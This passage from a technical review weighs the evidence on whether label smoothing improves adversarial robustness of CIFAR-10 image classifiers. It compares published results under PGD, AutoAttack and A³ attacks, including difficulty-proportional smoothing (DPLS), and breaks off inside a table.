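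Wu and colleagues nevertheless recommend giving more probability to the classes that an image resembles. They cite a 2022 paper by Paleka and Sanyal, which found that uniformly random label errors harmed robustness about as much as deliberate, worst-case corruption of the training data, and that human annotators' errors did less harm. This evidence bears on smoothing indirectly, because a random error gives one image a definite wrong label, which the network can memorize, whereas smoothing gives every image the average of such errors.

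### Memorized labels and the information in the weights

Yu and colleagues explain robust overfitting mainly by memorization. They tracked the size of the gradient of the adversarial loss with respect to a network's weights. It stayed nearly constant until robust overfitting began, then rose unevenly and didn't settle by the end of training. In ordinary training the gradient usually shrinks toward zero, but earlier studies saw similar growth when many labels were wrong and the network had begun to fit them.

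To formalize this, they split the expected training loss on perturbed images into three terms, where w stands for the weights and f for the network's output:

$$H(y'\mid x')+\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p(y'\mid x')\,\|\,f\big]-I(w;y'\mid x')$$

The first term is the uncertainty in the labels themselves. The second is the distance between the true label distribution and the network's output. The third, called the information in the weights, measures how much the weights reveal about the training labels once the images are known. This third term is subtracted, so a network can lower its training loss by storing more about individual labels, without predicting the true distribution any better. Yu and colleagues could not compute the term directly, so they estimated it using an upper bound and assumptions about normal distributions. The estimate rose during the same late phase of training.

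They then state a theorem about mixing labels with the uniform distribution. For some smoothing amount α, the weights hold no more information about the smoothed labels than they would about the original ones, up to a constant. This guarantee is weak because it could be met at α = 1, where every image has the same target, so the weights cannot store anything about the labels but the network cannot learn to classify either. The theorem does not identify a useful α between 0 and 1 or connect the information in the weights to robust accuracy. Kudo's result for ordinary training describes the same tendency more precisely, with the retained information falling along a known line as α rises.

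Yu and colleagues also argue that a better target should contain more information about the true label distribution than the uniform distribution does. That is reasonable, and the half-cat example supports it, but it doesn't follow from their theorem, which concerns only mixtures with the uniform distribution. Their training curves are more informative, showing that plain smoothed labels reduced robust overfitting only slightly compared with hard labels.

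*NoiLin* reports that adding label noise significantly reduces robust overfitting, although more noise should worsen the overfitting if label noise causes it. The method randomly replaces some labels with wrong ones in each pass through the data, and replaces more of them once robust overfitting begins.

The two findings are compatible if what matters is whether the network can memorize the error. A copied hard label stays the same in every pass, but a randomly chosen wrong label changes. If the method picks the wrong classes evenly, its average target is a smoothed label. Smoothing may therefore slow memorization even when the uniform distribution poorly describes where the attack has pushed the image.

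## How much does label smoothing add to adversarial training at the standard budget?

On CIFAR-10 at the standard budget of 8/255, moderate label smoothing typically raises the best AutoAttack accuracy of an adversarially trained network by less than one point, and sometimes not at all. It helps more when training continues past the best checkpoint, and in one comparison the smoothed network finished 4.4 points ahead. Gains can be larger under PGD than under stricter attacks. Most of these experiments date from 2020, so they measure what smoothing added to the training methods of that time.

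### Peak accuracy under AutoAttack

Pang and colleagues ran the most detailed test. They trained two networks with ten-step PGD for 110 epochs, changing only α. For each run, they reported the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD-10.

| α | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, PGD-10 | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet-34-10, clean | WideResNet-34-10, PGD-10 | WideResNet-34-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
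| 0 | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| 0.1 | 82.69% | 54.04% | 48.76% | 85.96% | 56.88% | 52.74% |
| 0.2 | 82.73% | 54.22% | 49.20% | 86.09% | 57.31% | 53.00% |
| 0.3 | 82.51% | 54.34% | 49.24% | 85.99% | 57.55% | 52.70% |
| 0.4 | 82.39% | 54.13% | 48.83% | 86.19% | 57.63% | 52.71% |

Every network trained with label smoothing was more accurate under AutoAttack than its hard-label counterpart. The largest gains were 0.73 points for the ResNet-18, at α = 0.3, and 0.81 points for the WideResNet, at α = 0.2. Clean accuracy hardly changed. On the WideResNet, accuracy under PGD-10 kept rising up to α = 0.4, while AutoAttack accuracy peaked at 0.2, so tuning α with PGD-10 would lead to too much smoothing.

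Pang and colleagues suggest that smoothing helps by calibrating the network's confidence, but they don't test this. Better calibration cannot be the whole explanation, because robust accuracy depends only on which class has the largest logit. If the gain is real, smoothing must also change the network's decision boundaries.

### Could the gain be chance?

Two runs of adversarial training with the same settings give slightly different results because the starting weights and the order of the images are random. Pang and colleagues report a single figure for each value of α, with no measure of this variation. They did train a TRADES model without smoothing five times, and its AutoAttack accuracy at a budget of 8/255 had a standard deviation of 0.10 points. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10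 with hard labels ten times and report 50.80% ± 0.23.

If 0.23 is the standard deviation of a single run, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.33. The best gains in the table are 2.2 and 2.5 times that. These multiples slightly exaggerate the evidence, because each gain is the best of four attempts. Averaged over the four values of α, the gains are 0.50 and 0.60 points, or about two standard deviations of the averaged difference. The four smoothed versions of each network also share one hard-label baseline, and a slightly unlucky baseline run would inflate all four gains. This makes it less impressive that all eight smoothed networks did better.

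In an independent check, Gowal and colleagues smoothed the labels of the CIFAR-10 training images and measured robust accuracy with a combination of attacks that gives almost the same figures as AutoAttack. They repeated the test with 500,000 additional training images, and in a further experiment smoothed only the labels of those additional images.

| Smoothing amount | CIFAR-10 only | CIFAR-10 labels smoothed, extra images added | Only the extra images' labels smoothed |
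|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.80% | 58.41% | 58.41% |
| 0.01 | 50.65% | 58.86% | 57.97% |
| 0.02 | 51.13% | 58.46% | 57.98% |
| 0.05 | 50.91% | 58.34% | 57.65% |
| 0.1 | 50.26% | 58.66% | 57.72% |
| 0.2 | 51.25% | 58.89% | 58.10% |

Without extra images, smoothing changed robust accuracy by an average of only 0.04 points, and the results rise and fall without a clear trend. Smoothing of 0.2 raised accuracy by 0.45 points, which roughly agrees with Pang and colleagues. Smoothing of 0.1 lowered it by 0.54 points, where Pang and colleagues had found gains of 0.25 and 0.55. The comparison may slightly favor smoothing, because each smoothed figure comes from whichever of two runs did better on separate validation images. Gowal and colleagues conclude that smoothing the labeled data has only minor effects.

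A small gain at α = 0.2 is therefore plausible, but these experiments can't establish its size. Measuring it would take repeated runs with and without smoothing, all under the same stricter attack.

### Smoothing labels that a classifier assigned

The last column of the table is more consistent. All five smoothing amounts lowered robust accuracy, by 0.31 to 0.76 points. The additional images came from a large collection of small web photographs, and an ordinary classifier had labeled them. Some of these labels must be wrong, so Gowal and colleagues had expected smoothing to help.

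This fits two findings about ordinary training. The best α shrinks as the dataset grows, and Wei and colleagues found that negative smoothing can work better when some labels are wrong. Image selection may also matter. It kept the images that a classifier scored highest for each class, so many are probably clear examples, and spreading probability uniformly across the classes makes their targets worse.

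None of this proves that the bias caused the loss. We would expect a simple bias to produce larger losses with more smoothing, but the smallest loss occurred at the largest smoothing amount.

### Does the gain add to other improvements?

A training trick can look useful because it makes up for a weakness that another trick also fixes, so Pang and colleagues combined smoothing with other changes. For example, they replaced the usual activation function, ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, with Softplus, a smooth curve of similar shape. They also tried smoothing with FastAT and FreeAT, two kinds of adversarial training that need less computation. FastAT uses a one-step attack, and FreeAT reuses computations between the attack and the weight update.

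| Network and training method | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, ReLU | 52.19% | 52.74% | 53.00% |
| WideResNet-34-10, Softplus | 52.70% | 53.01% | 52.91% |
| WideResNet-34-20, Softplus | 53.64% | 53.66% | 53.39% |
| WideResNet-34-10, FastAT | 44.06% | 44.50% | not reported |
| WideResNet-34-10, FreeAT | 45.66% | 45.91% | not reported |

With Softplus, the best gain from smoothing on the WideResNet-34-10 falls from 0.81 to 0.31 points. On the WideResNet-34-20, which is twice as wide, the gain almost disappears, and α = 0.2 lowers accuracy by 0.25 points. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing and smooth activations are "helpful, but not significant", especially in larger networks.

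Their recommended settings also change batch normalization, so that the network uses stored averages instead of statistics from the current batch while adversarial examples are being generated. With this change and Softplus, the WideResNet-34-10 scored 52.21% under AutoAttack with smoothing of 0.1, and 52.10% with smoothing of 0.2. The default network, with none of the three changes, scored 52.19%. The recommended combination raised clean accuracy from 86.07% to 86.34% with smoothing of 0.1 and 86.98% with 0.2, but it didn't make the network more robust.

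Other training settings affect robustness much more than label smoothing does. Raising weight decay, the penalty on large weights, from 0.0002 to 0.0005 increased the AutoAttack accuracy of the same hard-label network from 48.72% to 52.19%. That 3.5-point gain is over four times the largest gain from smoothing. Comparing a smoothed network from one paper with a hard-label network from another is therefore weak evidence about smoothing unless their weight decay and other settings match.

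Some of the strongest networks of 2020 did not use label smoothing. Pang and colleagues got their best result, 54.39% under AutoAttack, by changing only the weight decay in TRADES. Gowal and colleagues reached 57.20% without extra images by combining TRADES, a larger network, a different smooth activation function and weight averaging, which means testing the network with a running average of its weights instead of the latest ones. Weight averaging alone added about 1.4 points to their baseline, more than smoothing added in any of the AutoAttack comparisons of best checkpoints above.

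These figures also concern only one type of attack, which limits the largest change to any pixel value. In *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis*, Xiao, Qin and colleagues (2022) show that networks trained against one type of perturbation can be much weaker against others. Their network trained against this type of attack had 53.91% accuracy against attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the change, while a network trained against those attacks had 61.72%.

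### The final checkpoint

Label smoothing helps most when training continues past its best point. Yu and colleagues also trained a network with α = 0.2 in the 200-pass ResNet-18 experiment that illustrated robust overfitting earlier.

| Test | Labels | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | Hard | 80.7% | 82.4% | −1.6 |
| Clean images | Smoothed | 82.2% | 84.3% | −2.1 |
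| PGD-20 | Hard | 50.7% | 41.4% | 9.3 |
| PGD-20 | Smoothed | 53.7% | 48.9% | 4.8 |
| AutoAttack | Hard | 47.7% | 40.2% | 7.5 |
| AutoAttack | Smoothed | 48.4% | 44.6% | 3.9 |

At the best checkpoint, smoothing added 0.7 points under AutoAttack, almost exactly what Pang and colleagues found for the same network and α. At the final checkpoint, it added 4.4 points. Yu and colleagues report no repeated runs, but 4.4 points is far larger than the variation other researchers measured between runs at their best checkpoints.

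In Yu and colleagues' experiments, smoothing roughly halved the fall in robust accuracy under both attacks, so their claim that it fails to alleviate robust overfitting is too strong. But smoothing doesn't solve the problem. The smoothed network still lost 3.9 points, whereas some of the other methods they tested lost one point or less.

Most of this benefit disappears with early stopping, where smoothing adds only 0.7 points. The best hard-label checkpoint scored 47.7%, 3.1 points higher than the final smoothed one. Early stopping therefore helps more than smoothing, although it requires held-out images and repeated robustness tests during training.

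Early stopping can sacrifice clean accuracy, which is often still rising when robust accuracy peaks. With hard labels, training to the end raised clean accuracy by about 1.7 points and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 7.5 points. With smoothing, clean accuracy rose by 2.1 points and accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 3.9. Smoothing therefore makes late training easier to justify for a developer who values clean accuracy, although the loss of robustness is still nearly twice the gain in clean accuracy.

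Smoothing penalizes extra confidence, which may be why it helps late in training. Yu and colleagues found that the expected calibration error (ECE) of a hard-label network on PGD-10 examples rose from 0.18 at the best checkpoint to 0.43 at the final one. Over the same period, the network became more confident in both its wrong and correct predictions. The earlier finding that robust networks have low confidence doesn't rule out this explanation, since it concerned other networks and mainly clean images.

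### Gains that PGD overstates

In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, the measured gain from smoothing also depends heavily on the attack. At the best checkpoint, smoothing added 3.0 points under PGD-20 but only 0.7 under AutoAttack. At the final checkpoint, it added 7.5 points under PGD-20 and 4.4 under AutoAttack. A reader who saw only the PGD results would conclude that smoothing substantially raises peak robustness.

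Pang and colleagues used the same type of network and the same α but didn't find this discrepancy. Smoothing added 0.64 points under PGD-10 and 0.69 under AutoAttack. Their PGD test restarted from five random points, so one unlucky start for the attack was less likely to make a network look robust, and they trained for fewer passes over the data. Either difference might explain the disagreement, but neither experiment isolates the cause.

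They also ran longer attacks on the ResNet-18. The PGD-1000 results below are from ten restarts, and SPSA, which needs no gradients, ran for 10,000 steps.

| Attack | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-1000, cross-entropy loss | 52.31% | 52.85% | 52.92% | 53.02% | 52.96% |
| PGD-1000, margin loss | 50.55% | 50.59% | 50.90% | 50.85% | 50.44% |
| SPSA | 61.69% | 61.92% | 61.93% | 61.79% | 61.53% |

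There is no sign of the collapse that long attacks caused in networks trained with smoothing alone. SPSA also succeeded less often than PGD, as expected when gradients are informative. But smoothing helps less when the attack maximizes the margin loss. At α = 0.2 it adds 0.35 points, compared with 0.61 under cross-entropy, and at α = 0.4 it subtracts 0.11. Smoothing thus seems to make cross-entropy slightly less useful for finding adversarial examples, in addition to any real gain in robustness. Pang and colleagues warn about gradient masking and advise careful testing of any defense that uses smoothing.

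Heavier smoothing makes the discrepancy larger. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-18 networks on equal parts clean and adversarial images. They used label smoothing with α = 0.74, which sets the target to about 0.33 for the labeled class and 0.074 for each other class. They averaged each result over three networks and did not use early stopping. The table also includes TRADES and entropy maximization, an alternative to smoothing.

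| Attack at 8/255 | Hard labels | Label smoothing | Entropy maximization | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.47% | 88.31% | 87.87% | 84.01% |
| PGD-10 | 48.87% | 53.22% | 53.89% | 51.35% |
| PGD-20 | 44.61% | 47.40% | 48.72% | 47.82% |
| PGD-40 | 43.03% | 44.79% | 45.95% | 46.74% |
| PGD-40 on the margin loss | 43.63% | 43.75% | 44.52% | 45.78% |

The gain from smoothing shrinks from 4.35 points under PGD-10 to 1.76 under PGD-40 and 0.12 under the margin loss. PGD-10 is an especially weak test here because each step is a tenth of the budget. A pixel can move from its original value to the edge of the permitted range only if all ten steps go in the same direction, so no steps are left to correct a bad start.

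Smoothing raises the network's lowest accuracy under any of these attacks from 43.03% to 43.75%, a gain of 0.72 points. This is close to the gains at the best checkpoints in the other experiments, although AutoAttack might reduce the gain further. It is much less than the 4.4 points Yu and colleagues found at their final checkpoint, even though Jin and colleagues didn't stop early either. They used far more smoothing, included clean images in training and followed a different schedule, so the results aren't directly comparable.

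The benefit also varies between datasets. By the same lowest-accuracy measure, smoothing added 1.69 points on CIFAR-100, with α = 0.84. On SVHN, smoothing lowered accuracy by 0.62 points, though Jin and colleagues did not report results for the margin loss on that dataset.

### Entropy maximization as an alternative

Entropy maximization discourages confident predictions without changing the label. It keeps the ordinary hard-label loss and rewards the network for spreading out its own prediction:

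$$\ell_{\mathrm{EntM}}=-\log p_y-\lambda H(p)$$

where H(p) is the entropy of the prediction p.

Jin and colleagues used λ = 2 and chose α so that both methods have the same ideal prediction for a single image, with an even spread over the wrong classes. The methods differ in how severely they penalize departures from that even spread. With u as the uniform distribution, smoothing penalizes KL(u‖p), which grows without limit as any class probability approaches zero. Entropy maximization penalizes KL(p‖u), which never exceeds log K.

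Suppose a network assigns a picture probabilities of 0.50 for "cat", 0.42 for "dog" and 0.01 for each of the other eight classes. The smoothing divergence is 1.54 and the entropy divergence is 1.22. If "dog" rises to 0.492 and each of the other eight classes falls to 0.001, the smoothing divergence more than doubles, to 3.36, while the entropy divergence rises only to 1.55. Entropy maximization therefore penalizes a network less than label smoothing does for giving "truck" almost no probability when "cat" and "dog" remain about equally likely.

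This difference could explain why entropy maximization was more robust than smoothing under every direct attack in the table at this budget. By the lowest-accuracy measure, entropy maximization added 1.49 points on CIFAR-10, about twice as much as smoothing, and it also did better on CIFAR-100 and SVHN. But Jin and colleagues didn't measure which wrong classes received the probability, so the explanation is untested. TRADES was more robust than either method on CIFAR-10, but it lost almost four points of clean accuracy.

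They also tried to defeat entropy maximization with an attack designed for it, which used smoothed labels in its loss and searched for the most damaging amount of smoothing. On CIFAR-10, this attack reduced accuracy to 45.05%, slightly below the 45.21% they give for TRADES. They then tried 10,000 random perturbations on each image where the gradient-based attack had failed, and found no adversarial examples.

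To explain the gain, Jin and colleagues measured the logit gap and how quickly the logits change with the input, using 2,000 test images. Adding entropy maximization to adversarial training shrank the average gap from 6.12 to 1.12 and the rate of change even more, from 10.69 to 0.84. The average ratio of the gap to the rate of change, an estimate of the distance to the decision boundary similar to that of Shafahi and colleagues, rose nearly fivefold, from 0.64 to 2.99. Accuracy under a PGD attack with a Euclidean budget of 0.5 rose only 2.3 points, from 59.1% to 61.4%, so the estimate greatly exaggerates how much harder the network is to attack.

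## Does label smoothing fail at larger perturbation budgets?

The most direct evidence comes from tests at budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Ordinary label smoothing raised or lowered the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by less than half a percentage point, with no trend as the budget grew. These results give reason to expect little benefit from smoothing, but they don't show that it fails at larger budgets. The warning that it does is based on experiments at 8/255.

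### Where the warning comes from

In *Soften to Defend*, Yu and colleagues support their warning about strong perturbations by citing the study by Pang and colleagues and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues give advice on testing defenses.

Pang and colleagues tested at a budget of 8/255 and use "strong" to describe attacks, not budgets. Under strong attacks, they found the small benefit described earlier. They also caution that too much smoothing can reduce robustness and that smoothing can mask gradients. On gradient masking, they refer readers to Carlini and colleagues' advice on testing.

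Both cautions concern the amount of smoothing, not the size of the perturbation. Yu and colleagues choose α = 0.2 for their experiments, citing Pang and colleagues' finding that excessive smoothing is harmful. A warning about strong smoothing may therefore have been misread as one about strong perturbations. Wu and colleagues write that mild smoothing can improve robustness, but that overly smooth labels weaken a network's ability to tell classes apart and make gradient masking more likely.

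The experiments in *Soften to Defend* also use 8/255, and the smoothed network was more robust than the hard-label one under both attacks and at both checkpoints. Yu and colleagues base their warning on the argument that a uniform distribution is unlikely to match the true one and can't express which classes resemble each other. That argument applies at any budget, so it doesn't by itself show that smoothing gets worse as ε grows.

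Label smoothing may fail at larger perturbation budgets because the mismatch between copied labels and perturbed images grows. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee et al.) offers another possible explanation. A larger budget makes some training images much harder to learn but leaves others almost as easy as before, so a single amount of smoothing suits fewer of them.

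### How the budget separates easy images from hard ones

In this work, a hard example is a training image that the network is slow to learn. Lee and colleagues count how often the network misclassifies each unperturbed image during training, and rank all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by that count.

They explain the effect of the budget with a linear classifier for two classes. An image at distance d from the decision boundary, on the correct side, gets a probability of σ(d) for its true class, where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). An attack moves the image a distance ε toward the boundary, which leaves a probability of σ(d − ε). If all images have about the same overall size, the gradient that an image contributes to training is proportional to the missing probability:

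$$1-\sigma(d-\varepsilon)=\sigma(\varepsilon-d)$$

Take a hard image at distance 1 and an easy one at distance 4. (These distances are in the units of the model, not in pixel values.)

| Budget in the model | Hard image | Easy image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Lee and colleagues prove that the difference grows with the budget as long as ε is below the average of the two distances, here 2.5. Past that point it shrinks, as the last row shows, because the attack has made the easy image hard as well. The theorem therefore can't support the claim that the difference between the two kinds of image grows without limit.

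Measurements on real networks match the first part of this pattern. Lee and colleagues trained networks at budgets of 0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 and measured the distance between each prediction and its hard label late in training. The distance stayed small at every budget for the 10,000 easiest images but rose markedly with the budget for the 10,000 hardest.

They also trained networks on only one of these two subsets. The table gives test accuracy, with robust accuracy measured under a strict attack described below.

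| Training budget | Easiest 10,000, clean | Easiest 10,000, robust | Hardest 10,000, clean | Hardest 10,000, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.46% | – | 77.60% | – |
| 2/255 | 75.66% | 62.00% | 45.47% | 22.54% |
| 4/255 | 69.65% | 51.51% | 32.17% | 9.04% |
| 8/255 | 61.63% | 39.56% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

In ordinary training, a network learns about as much from the hardest images as from the easiest ones. But at perturbation budgets of 4/255 and above, a network trained only on hard images has slightly lower accuracy under attack than the 10% expected from random guessing.

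### Memorizing the hard images

A network can still fit these images if it is trained on them often enough. Lee and colleagues trained one network on all of CIFAR-10 and another without the 5,000 hardest images, then attacked both networks on those 5,000. The first network reached up to 100% accuracy and the second 0%. When they repeated this with the 5,000 easiest images, the network trained without them still classified many correctly. They conclude that adversarial training fits hard images only by memorizing them.

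The 0% is less surprising than it looks, because Lee and colleagues chose images that a network kept getting wrong, and a network that has never trained on such images will probably get them wrong too. A more informative result is that the correct labels of these images made little difference to robustness. Replacing the labels of the 5,000 hardest images with random ones lowered final robust accuracy only from 46.07% to 45.67%, though clean accuracy fell from 86.82% to 82.31%. Removing the images altogether raised robust accuracy to 48.81%, so training on them had reduced robustness.

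To explain the harm, Lee and colleagues describe images by three kinds of features:

- A robust feature is evidence for the class that the attack is too weak to reverse.
- Non-robust features are weaker evidence, which the attack can reverse.
- A memorization feature acts like a robust feature on training images and like a non-robust one on new images.

In Lee and colleagues' model, hard images have no robust feature. Adversarial training puts no weight on the non-robust features and divides the weight between the other two kinds, in proportion to the number of normal and hard images. Each extra hard image moves some weight toward a feature that fails on new images. They prove that this lowers robust accuracy on both normal and hard new images.

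The model's sharp division doesn't hold for real images. Removing the 10,000 hardest images, a fifth of the training set, raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36%, but removing more began to undo the gain, so some of the images ranked as hard must contain useful evidence. The best cut-off also changed with the perturbation budget, and removing hard images helped less at smaller budgets. Clean accuracy fell from 87.19% to 84.70%.

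### Smoothing each image according to its difficulty

Difficulty proportional label smoothing, or DPLS, keeps the hard images but asks the network to be less certain about them. It works as follows.

1. Train with hard labels for the first 90 of 110 passes through the data. In each pass, record which unperturbed images the network gets wrong.
2. Rescale the resulting counts so that the easiest image has a difficulty s of 0 and the hardest a difficulty of 1.
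3. Give the annotated class of image i the weight

$$w_i = 1-(1-w_{\min})\,s_i$$

and divide the remainder equally among the wrong classes.

4. Finish training with these labels.

On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues set w_min to 0.5. The easiest image keeps its hard label, while the hardest gets 0.5 for its annotated class and 0.056 for each other class, equivalent to label smoothing with α = 0.56. That happens to be the best α for the cat that lost half its probability to an attack. Most images are much closer to the easy end. The average weight on the annotated class is 0.897, which implies an average difficulty of about 0.21.

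Unlike standard label smoothing, DPLS varies the amount of smoothing by image. It still divides that amount equally among the incorrect classes, so a hard picture of a cat gets the same target probability for "truck" as for "dog".

Lee and colleagues offer a theorem that the best weights are proportional to the strength of each image's robust feature, but the proof doesn't quite establish this. It minimizes a linear function of the weights, subject only to each weight lying between 0.5 and 1, and a linear function generally reaches its minimum at such limits. In a two-class problem, that would mean hard labels for some images and completely uniform targets for the rest. The argument gives a reason to smooth the labels of difficult images more, but the support for making the weights proportional comes from the experiments.

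### The same comparison at three budgets

The main experiment compares four versions of adversarial training: hard labels, hard labels without the hardest 10% of images, ordinary label smoothing, and DPLS. All use a WideResNet-28-10. Ordinary smoothing gives every annotated class a weight of 0.9 (α = 0.11), so that its average smoothing is about the same as that of DPLS. Lee and colleagues changed the perturbation budget in training and testing together.

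Their strictest test is Adaptive Auto Attack (A³), which Ye Liu and colleagues proposed in 2022. It adapts its random starting points and stops early on images that seem unlikely to yield a successful attack, to focus computation on the rest. The CIFAR-10 results under A³ follow.

| Training method and budget | Hard labels | Hardest 10% removed | Label smoothing | DPLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 2/255 | 83.04% | 82.70% | 83.13% | 84.51% |
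| PGD, 4/255 | 71.96% | 72.64% | 71.55% | 74.01% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 51.80% | 52.56% | 51.99% | 54.03% |
| TRADES, 2/255 | 84.29% | 83.69% | 83.96% | 84.79% |
| TRADES, 4/255 | 73.50% | 73.32% | 73.67% | 74.47% |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 54.08% | 54.64% | 54.02% | 55.19% |

As the budget rises, ordinary smoothing changes accuracy by +0.09, −0.41 and +0.19 points with PGD training, and by −0.33, +0.17 and −0.06 points with TRADES. The six changes average −0.06 points. Lee and colleagues report no repeated runs, but differences of this size are about what other researchers saw between two runs with identical settings. Neither training method has its worst result at 8/255, the largest budget, as it would if larger budgets made ordinary smoothing steadily worse.

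DPLS helps in every row, and its gain grows with the budget, from 1.47 to 2.05 to 2.23 points with PGD training and from 0.50 to 0.97 to 1.11 points with TRADES. The effect of removing hard images also rises with the budget, from a loss at 2/255 to a gain at 8/255. Both trends fit the idea that hard images do more damage at larger budgets.

The trend in DPLS is weaker than it seems, though, because there are more errors to correct at a larger budget. With PGD training, hard labels leave an error rate of 17.0% at 2/255 and 48.2% at 8/255. DPLS removes 8.7% of the errors at the smaller budget and 4.6% at the larger one. With TRADES, it removes 3.2% and 2.4%. The benefit of DPLS therefore grows with the budget when measured in points of accuracy, but shrinks when measured as the share of errors corrected.

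### Why equal smoothing achieves so little

Ordinary smoothing and DPLS spread about the same total probability over the wrong classes, so the difference must come from which images receive it. Lee and colleagues tested this by smoothing only part of the training set, with a weight of 0.9 on the annotated class. Smoothing the hardest images raised robust accuracy about as much as removing them did, with a smaller loss of clean accuracy. Smoothing the easiest images lowered robust accuracy. When every image gets the same smoothing, the two effects largely cancel.

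This agrees with the earlier squared-error calculation, in which an α of 0.2 reduced the target's error for blurred pictures but more than doubled it for a clear one. Here, the harm is lower robust accuracy.

Results from a mild version of DPLS support the same conclusion. With w_min = 0.9, even the hardest image gets no more smoothing than ordinary label smoothing applies to every image, and the average weight on the annotated class is 0.98. This version raises robust accuracy by 0.57 points at 8/255, while ordinary smoothing raises it by only 0.19 points despite applying five times as much smoothing on average.

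| Weight on the annotated class of the hardest image | Average weight | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under A³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 1.0 | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 87.73% | 52.37% |
| 0.7 | 0.94 | 87.25% | 53.17% |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 87.13% | 54.03% |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 86.09% | 54.29% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 85.20% | 53.92% |

In the last row, the hardest image has a perfectly uniform target, which removes its label. This lowers clean accuracy by two points, but robustness is still 2.1 points higher than with hard labels.

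To test whether the soft label matters at all or hard images should simply count for less, Lee and colleagues kept the hard labels and reduced the weight of each image's loss according to its difficulty. With PGD training at 8/255, this reached 53.2%, compared with 54.03% for DPLS. With TRADES, it reached 54.88%, compared with 55.19%. So roughly two thirds of the gain comes from weakening the influence of hard images. The uniform distribution may describe those images poorly and still weaken their influence. DPLS also kept clean accuracy 0.7 to 1.0 points higher than reweighting did.

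Using some measure of difficulty matters more than which measure is used. DPLS scored between 52.73% and 53.38% with PGD training when it measured difficulty by the cross-entropy loss, the distance between prediction and label, or a published difficulty score from ordinarily trained networks. It scored highest when it measured difficulty by counting misclassifications.

DPLS also helps most with the harder classes. Lee and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into two groups of five classes. Robust accuracy rose from 67.62% to 68.66% for airplanes, automobiles, horses, ships and trucks, and from 35.98% to 39.44% for birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs. The classes in the second group are easy to confuse with each other, so an even split of the remaining probability is probably least accurate there. DPLS may still leave room for improvement in these classes.

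### How far to trust the comparison

Lee and colleagues applied every method from pass 90 of 110 onward, ten passes before the learning rate first drops, so the network in the ordinary-smoothing rows trained on smoothed labels for only the last 20 passes. Pang and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule but tested different values of α, each set for the whole training run, and found gains of 0.25 and 0.55 points at α = 0.1. The late start could explain why Lee and colleagues found less benefit.

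Their tests of DPLS suggest that it doesn't. They took difficulty scores from pass 90 and retrained with DPLS from different starting points.

| Pass at which DPLS begins | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.69% | 55.05% |
| 50 | 54.09% | 55.11% |
| 90 | 54.03% | 55.19% |
| 100 | 53.76% | 54.93% |

The results differ by at most 0.40 points with PGD training and 0.26 points with TRADES. Nobody has shown that the same holds for ordinary smoothing, but if it benefited greatly from an early start, these differences would probably be larger.

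Lee and colleagues state that they tested the best checkpoint when they removed hard images in varying numbers, but they don't say which checkpoint they used for the main comparison. The hard-label accuracy of 51.80% at 8/255 appears to come from a best checkpoint, because the final accuracy they report for a PGD-trained network in the random-label experiment is 46.07%. If so, the relevant comparison is with the gain of about 0.7 points that Yu and colleagues and Pang and colleagues found at their best checkpoints with α = 0.2. The three-budget comparison would then provide little evidence about the 4.4-point gain that Yu and colleagues found at the end of a much longer run.

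Lee and colleagues may also have tuned ordinary smoothing too little. They set its amount to match the average of DPLS instead of searching for the best value. The experiment therefore seems to compare two ways of distributing a fixed amount of smoothing, and a better-chosen α might add a few tenths of a point to the ordinary version.

The published DPLS algorithm uses the softened label in the attack as well as in the weight update, which can turn the attack in the wrong direction when the network is more confident than its target. DPLS might therefore help partly by weakening the training attack on hard images. This can't explain the gains with TRADES, where the attack compares the network's outputs with each other and doesn't use the label. The absence of this effect might explain why those gains are only about half as large, but another possible reason is that the label plays a smaller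 part in TRADES.

Gradient masking doesn't seem to account for the gain on CIFAR-10. With PGD training at 8/255, DPLS raised accuracy by 2.14 points under an ensemble attack that includes Margin Decomposition, which Ma and colleagues had used to show that label smoothing's robustness was overestimated. It raised accuracy by 1.01 points under RayS, which uses only the predicted class and no gradients. With TRADES, the gains were 1.08 and 1.27 points, respectively.

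DPLS adds less when combined with stronger training methods. Lee and colleagues tested it with three of them at 8/255. The gains were 0.55 points with adversarial weight perturbation, which also perturbs the network's weights; 0.99 points with MART, which emphasizes misclassified images; and 0.55 points with robust self-training using a million generated images. Like ordinary smoothing, DPLS apparently provides some of the same benefit as other ways of limiting overfitting.

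### SVHN and the claim of no improvement

Lee and colleagues conclude that ordinary smoothing does not improve robustness, but their results on four datasets at 8/255 are more mixed. The table gives the change from hard labels under A³, in points. STL-10 contains larger photographs in ten classes, with only 5,000 training images.

| Dataset | PGD, label smoothing | PGD, DPLS | TRADES, label smoothing | TRADES, DPLS |
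|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +0.19 | +2.23 | −0.06 | +1.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.31 | +1.97 | −0.22 | +1.63 |
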